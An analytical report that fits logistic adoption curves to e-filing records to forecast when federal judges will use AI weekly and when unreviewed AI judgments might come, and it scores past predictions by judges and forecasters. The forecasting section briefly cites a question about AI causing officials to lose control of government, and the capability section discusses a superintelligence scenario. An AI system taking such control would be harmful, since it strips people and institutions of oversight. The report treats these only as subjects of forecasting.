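In Brazil, CNJ counted 11.2% of new cases as electronic in 2009 and 90.3% in 2019. The odds rose from 0.126 to 9.31, so their logarithm rose by 4.30, from −2.07 to 2.23. Over ten years, this gives a k of 0.43 per year. The time to go from 10% to 90% is ln(81)/k, or 4.39/0.43, which is about ten years.

| Record | First point | Second point | k per year | 10-to-90 time |
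|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, new court cases | 11.2%, 2009 | 90.3%, 2019 | 0.43 | 10 years |
| US individual tax returns | 20.1%, 1998 | 54.5%, 2006 | 0.195 | 23 years |
| US federal district and bankruptcy courts | 7%, 2000 | 69%, October 2004 | 0.70 | 6 years |

The Brazilian rate is the most reliable. A least-squares line through all eleven yearly figures gives 0.45, almost the same as the rate calculated from the two end points alone. The rate for tax is also fairly steady, at 0.22 from 1995 to 2015.

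The federal courts' rate is less precise. U.S. Courts listed every court on the system in October 2004, but the earlier count of 14 pilot courts is dated only to the year 2000. The rate is 0.70 if measured from January of that year and 0.88 if measured from December. The courts then went from 69% to 93% in 13 months, a rate of about 1.7. They were following an installation timetable, which need not follow a logistic curve, so 0.70 is the cautious choice.

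None of the three records covers judges. Applying their rates to judges assumes that judges adopt a tool about as fast as courts install one or taxpayers switch to one.

### What the method would have predicted

Suppose a forecaster in Brazil had drawn the curve from the 2009 figure and the latest one available. In the table, 2017.8 means a point most of the way from the 2017 figure to the 2018 figure.

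| Latest figure used | k | Predicted date of 50% | Predicted date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.29 | 2016.1 | 2023.7 |
| 2012 | 0.23 | 2017.8 | 2027.2 |
| 2013 | 0.31 | 2015.7 | 2022.7 |
| 2014 | 0.38 | 2014.5 | 2020.3 |
| What happened | | 2014.4 | 2018.9 |

All of these forecasts predicted dates that were too late. The 2012 forecast put the 90% date eight years too late, and was less accurate than the forecast from a year earlier because e-filing happened to grow slowly in 2012. Growth then picked up sharply, with k averaging 0.54 over the next three years, though the figures up to 2012 had shown no sign of this.

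For electronic filing of American tax returns, the projected date depends heavily on which years and counts are used. Extending the 1998–2006 rate puts 80% in early 2012, and the true figure for 2012 was 80.4%. This simple projection was closer than the IRS's own diffusion model, which forecast 71% for that year. Extending only the 2006–2008 trend gives 2023 with the full-year figure of 58% for 2008, or about 2017 with the 60% that some sources give. Leaving out the one-off stimulus returns raises the 2008 figure by five percentage points and moves the date to about 2013.

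The growth rate, k, jumped in 2011, the first year of the mandate for tax preparers. It was about 0.16 from 2008 to 2010, excluding the stimulus returns, then 0.41 in 2011 and 0.16 again in 2012. Some of the jump came from the IRS's decision to stop mailing out paper forms. Without the jump, electronic returns would have passed 80% in 2013, about a year and a half later than they did. The long trend was right about 2012 partly by luck, because the mandate offset an earlier slowdown in growth.

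Few people could have forecast that mandate. In February 2007 the IRS Oversight Board advised Congress against specific mandates for preparers of individual returns and wanted the IRS to exhaust its incentives first. Less than three years later, Congress passed such a mandate.

Extrapolating from early data can also give dates that are too early. The share of tax returns filed electronically with the IRS grew from 3.7% in 1990 to about one in eight in 1994, which points to half of all returns by 2000. But the share fell in 1995 and did not reach half until 2005. For the federal courts, by contrast, extrapolating from one court in January 1996 and 14 in 2000 puts 90% adoption at about 2008, nearly three years too late.

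These errors run from five years early to about eleven years late, and they cover only technologies that eventually succeeded. Oklahoma's courts planned e-filing pilots for 2016 but still had no e-filing in 2022, so a forecast based on that plan would have been wrong by at least six years.

### When half of US federal judges would use AI every week

In December 2025, 22.4% of the judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues used AI at work weekly or daily. The log-odds of that share are ln(0.224/0.776), or −1.24, and the log-odds of 50% are zero. If the log-odds rise by k per year, the share will reach 50% in 1.24/k years. That is 1.8 years at the federal courts' e-filing rate, 2.9 years at Brazil's and 6.4 years at the rate for American tax returns.

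| Milestone and assumptions | k = 0.70 | k = 0.43 | k = 0.195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of judges, starting from 22.4% | autumn 2027 | late 2028 | spring 2032 |
| Half, starting from 14% | mid-2028 | early 2030 | spring 2035 |
| Half, starting from 31% | early 2027 | autumn 2027 | early 2030 |
| Half, with a ceiling of 80% | early 2028 | spring 2029 | spring 2033 |
| Half, with a ceiling of 60% | end of 2028 | late 2030 | late 2036 |
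| 90% of judges, starting from 22.4% | late 2030 | end of 2033 | mid-2043 |

The starting figures of 14% and 31% assume that the judges who didn't reply were half as likely or one and a half times as likely to use AI weekly as those who did. The formula applies a ceiling by dividing each share by it before taking the odds. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, which is one reason to consider a ceiling of 80%. If none of the 38% who had never used AI ever took it up, the ceiling would be near 60%. If the ceiling is below 50%, use never reaches the milestone.

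A ceiling that low looks unlikely. In the same survey, 38% of judges used AI weekly or daily outside work, so at least about one judge in six used it that often outside work but not in chambers. If those judges also used it weekly at work, weekly use there would reach 38% even if no other judge took it up. Nearly half (45.5%) said that court administrators had not offered them AI training, and three-quarters of those who were offered it attended. Training greatly increased judges' use of AI in the Pakistani trial, so a national training programme could raise k, as the preparers' mandate did for tax returns.

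The forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the starting figure, and the right rate will be hard to determine soon. At the three rates, weekly use in December 2026 would be 37%, 31% or 26%. A repeat survey with 112 replies would have a margin of error of eight or nine points, so it could barely distinguish the fastest rate from the slowest. By December 2027, weekly use would be 54%, 41% or 30%, and even a small survey could rule out either the fastest or the slowest rate.

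All of this concerns federal judges. The weekly-use milestone requires half of all judges in the country to use AI weekly, and most judges sit in state courts. There is no random sample of state judges on which to base a calculation.

Drafting starts from a much lower base, with only two of 110 federal judges (1.8%) saying they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. By the same formula, half of judges would do so by 2031, 2035 or 2046. These dates are unreliable because they rest on two judges' answers. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%, which at Brazil's rate would put the date anywhere from 2032 to 2040. A judge who drafts one order with AI also counts the same as one who drafts them all, so AI drafting would reach half of all written judgments later than these dates, unless a court system builds it into its software for everyone, as some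 Brazilian courts have begun to do.

### Whether AI will spread like e-filing

The best argument that AI will spread faster is that it already has. Hardly any judges can have used generative AI weekly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and about a fifth of federal judges did three years later. Brazil's e-filing took six years from its founding law to reach a fifth of new cases. If 1% of federal judges were weekly users at the end of 2022, the growth rate k has been about 1.1 since then, and at that rate half would be weekly users by early 2027. The 1% is a guess, and a lower guess would make the rate higher.

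AI can spread this quickly because judges can start using it on their own, which they couldn't do with e-filing, and because it keeps getting better. An electronic filing system did much the same thing in 2005 as in 2001, but a judge who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 because it invented cases would find a very different tool today.

But the first users are the easiest to win over. IRS officials learned this after their first 50 million electronic filers, and the judges who already use AI weekly are presumably those who like it best. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that AI will spread slowly. They separate four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, individual decisions to use it, and the wider changes in organisations, norms and laws that let use spread. Each stage has its own speed limit,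 and a sudden advance in methods doesn't raise the limits on the later stages.

Their main evidence is a set of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as reoffend or mistreat a child. They found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that it is spreading unusually fast elsewhere. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers three years after those went on sale. But generative AI took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and computers were far more expensive to try.

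The point about working hours also applies to judges, since nobody knows what share of their working time judges who use AI weekly spend using it. The evidence on old statistical techniques applies less well, because an agency must build and validate a risk model for its own cases, whereas a judge can start using a general-purpose model right away. The working-hours figures are also more than two years old.

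Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity may be more useful for courts than the one with computers. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity, because factories gained much only after their owners rearranged them around production lines. Similarly, a judge who gets a memo in ten minutes still has to wait three months for the hearing date. On this view, half of judges could be using AI individually in 2028 while the courts' speed and procedures hardly change for another decade.

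Critics of the essay mostly accept this part of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that diffusion is slow where safety matters and that institutions hold it back, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much AI will change. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* finds a deeper disagreement between the essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, whereas the essay argues that progress depends on feedback from real use, so slow adopters also slow the technology's development. If the scenario is closer to the truth, courts could be offered systems far beyond today's before they have finished writing policies for the current ones.

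AI also touches the part of the job that judges guard most closely, and its failures are public. If an e-filing system loses a document, the lawyer sends it again, but if an opinion cites a case that doesn't exist, newspapers report it and name the judge. Stanford HAI reports more than 1,700 legal cases involving invented facts, cases or laws by July 2026. A few scandals could make judges stop using AI for a while, and a logistic curve can't represent that decline.

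If AI spreads at the same rate as Brazil's e-filing, half of federal judges will use it weekly by late 2028. Doubling that rate moves the date about seventeen months earlier, to spring 2027, while halving it moves the date almost three years later, to autumn 2031. A range around late 2028 should therefore extend further after that date than before it. The faster rates look more likely for research and summary, where a judge can start alone and throw away a bad result.

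### Decisions need a different kind of forecast

The formula cannot be applied to AI that decides cases without review. No court is reliably known to use AI this way in contested cases, so the starting share is zero, and the logarithm of zero odds is undefined. Even a small positive share would help little, because the next step depends on a legislature rather than on how many judges have seen a colleague use AI this way.

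The closest thing to a record comes from German income tax, where rule-based software completed 16.7% of assessments in 2024 without review by an official. From 2022 to 2024 the national logistic growth rate, k, was 0.15, which would bring the share to half around 2034. If the share instead keeps rising by 1.9 percentage points a year, as it did over that period, it would reach half in about 2041. Berlin's longer record looks more linear than logistic, so the later date deserves more weight. Both dates are for simple cases, under a law that has permitted fully automated assessment since 2017.

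Agencies may reach reviewed decisions much sooner. The law usually permits them, and an agency head can switch every case of one type to a new tool on the same day, so the share of reviewed decisions can jump from zero to nearly 100%. The Home Office's asylum tools took up to two years to go from pilot to general use, so an agency with a large caseload that starts a pilot in 2027 could pass the milestone for agency decisions in 2028 or 2029. That depends mostly on whether the tool's proposals are accurate enough for officials to tolerate.

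Legislation on automated decisions and AI has taken between one and seven years, and buying a system can take up to two more. Adding these steps together, if a government published a bill in early 2027, the first 1,000 unreviewed judgments could come at any time from about 2029 to 2035. No government is known to have started, and each year without a bill makes both ends of the range a year later.

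The order of adoption will probably depend on the type of case. The most likely early candidates are small money claims, where both sides agree to let a machine decide and the facts are mostly in documents, and the calculation of compensation for injuries. On injury compensation, Sir Geoffrey Vos, who led the civil courts of England and Wales and was due to retire in autumn 2026, cites a French group, Le Club des Juristes, which recommends considering algorithms for such claims (*Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos, 2026). He regards the calculation as largely mechanical once the software has access to every recent award. This fits the experiments, in which models did best when the facts were settled. A dispute like Ms Hall's, where two people describe the same conversation differently, would come much later, and criminal trials later still, if at all.

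Human review may also weaken before any law removes it. In a Sydney lecture in August 2026, reported in Legal Futures' *Vos*, Vos warned that a judge given 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them under time pressure. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that some judges would use language models outside the official guidance. Courts would then in effect be issuing AI decisions that every official count still recorded as human.

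### What judges and scholars have predicted

Vos has made the most specific predictions of any senior judge. In February 2026, according to the Law Gazette, he said that people were "very likely" to want machines to decide their minor disputes once they understood how much faster and cheaper this would be. In April he called it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. This would at first require the parties' agreement, which he expected to become automatic quickly. He wants new legislation and a careful public debate first. He expects human judges to keep the final appeals about basic rights and the development of legal principles.

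Vos's Sydney lecture was more cautious about timing. He thought that, at least in common law countries, using AI to advise judges on outcomes was still some way off, and that change would be slow at first and might then accelerate, as on an S-curve. *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he urged lawyers there to resist autonomous decisions made without the parties' fully informed consent. Vos gives no dates, so nobody can mark these predictions right or wrong. They fit well with the order that the law and the experiments suggest, but Vos helped shape that law, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

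His most doubtful claim is that the public will accept machine decisions. Posner doubts it and, according to the University of Chicago Law School, thinks language models are unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon. Attitudes may differ considerably between groups. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), cited by Ferrari and colleagues, found that Black participants rated courts notably higher for legitimacy and fair procedure when AI was involved than White and Hispanic participants did.

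In his annual report at the end of 2023, John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, predicted that human judges would "be around for a while" and that AI would significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts (Bloomberg Government, *Chief Justice Roberts Touts AI in Annual Report Avoiding Ethics*, 2023). TribLive also reports his remark that legal research might soon be "unimaginable" without AI.

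Richard Susskind, a British writer who has worked on technology for lawyers since 1981, has been making predictions long enough that the early ones can be checked. In his 1996 book *The Future of Law*, he looked twenty years ahead. He assessed the book himself in Legal Talk Network's *Richard Susskind How Technology Will Change Justice* (2020). The Law Gazette has looked back at other forecasts he made in the 1990s, including one that courts would accept documents electronically and hold hearings by video.

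| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Susskind, 1990s: the internet becomes the natural first place to look for information | within 15 years | right, and well ahead of time |
| Susskind, 1996: technology transforms legal practice and the courts | 2016 | direction right, timing about five years out, by his own estimate |
| Roberts, 2023: human judges remain for a while | no date | right so far |
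| Roberts, 2023: legal research may soon be unimaginable without AI | "soon" | not yet true of federal judges in December 2025, when 30% used AI for it |
| US state court staff, 2025: another 17% of respondents' courts get generative AI | spring 2026 | no sign of the increase |

An error of five years in a twenty-year forecast is respectable, and it is similar to the errors in the back-tests. However, Susskind judged his own forecast, and "transformation" is vague enough to allow a generous judgment.

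In an interview with Kaplan in *Looking Ahead at 2020*, Susskind predicted that by 2030 online courts would be the dominant way of resolving low-value disputes and many others. He meant courts in which human judges decide cases from evidence and arguments that the parties submit electronically, with no hearing in person or by video. Most of Brazil's first-instance court units have joined the fully remote scheme, but many of them may still hold live video hearings, which wouldn't count. English courts finished their digital reform five years late. With four years left, the prediction looks plausible for some countries, but 2030 looks too early for most.

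In 2020 Susskind also suggested that AI could tell people their chances of success and even provide automated determinations, as reported in Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts*. People already ask chatbots about their chances. The suggestion about automated determinations can't be scored, because he said only that a future system could offer them.

### Forecasting platforms

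Forecasting websites collect probabilities from many people, and the average often beats a single expert. But very few people have made forecasts about AI in courts. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *Will the Brazilian judiciary introduce some kind of AI jurisdiction before 2030?* stood at 56% in January 2025. An optional scheme would count, but decisions that AI makes secretly under a human judge's name would not. In March 2025, Brazil's national council forbade rulings that rest only on AI output. The true chance is probably lower than 56% now, because someone would have to repeal or get round that rule within about three years.

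Forecasts on a broader question vary so widely that such figures deserve little weight. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had a median forecast of 7.9% from 16 forecasters in a copy of the page from January 2025. Two months later, a handful of traders on Manifold put the same question at 34%. Another Metaculus page lists it at 60%. The question came from a Forecasting Research Institute study of which events would be most informative to experts about catastrophic risk from AI. It seems to concern officials losing control of government, which is far more extreme than AI proposing benefit decisions.

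The one long-range question about robot judges, Metaculus' *What percentage of predictions about "robotic judges" in 2070 will Terence Mauri get right?* (2021), had a median answer of 7.7%. This is the share of Mauri's claims that forecasters expected to come true, not the probability of robot judges. No expert panel seems to have published dates for any of the levels of AI use in courts or agencies.

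### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Forecasters have studied AI's abilities far more than its adoption. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this they calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

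The group's record is better than most, but its dates still move a lot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the numerical predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found that real progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, METR's figures implied a speed-up, and less than three months earlier the group's model had put the chance of one that large at under 4%.

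If these forecasts are roughly right, and judges adopt AI at Brazil's rate, AI will be able to do a judge's research, drafting and probably reasoning better than a judge before half of federal judges use it every week. Lack of ability would then no longer delay adoption at any level, including for cases like Ms Hall's, where the system would be able to identify the need to ring the warehouse. Very capable AI could also do some of the slow work of adoption, such as connecting a tool to an old case management system or testing it on thousands of past cases. This is the best reason to give the 0.70 column more weight than the 0.195 column for assistance. Greater ability would do much less to speed the adoption of unreviewed judgments, because a legislature can take just as long to debate a bill however capable the AI is.
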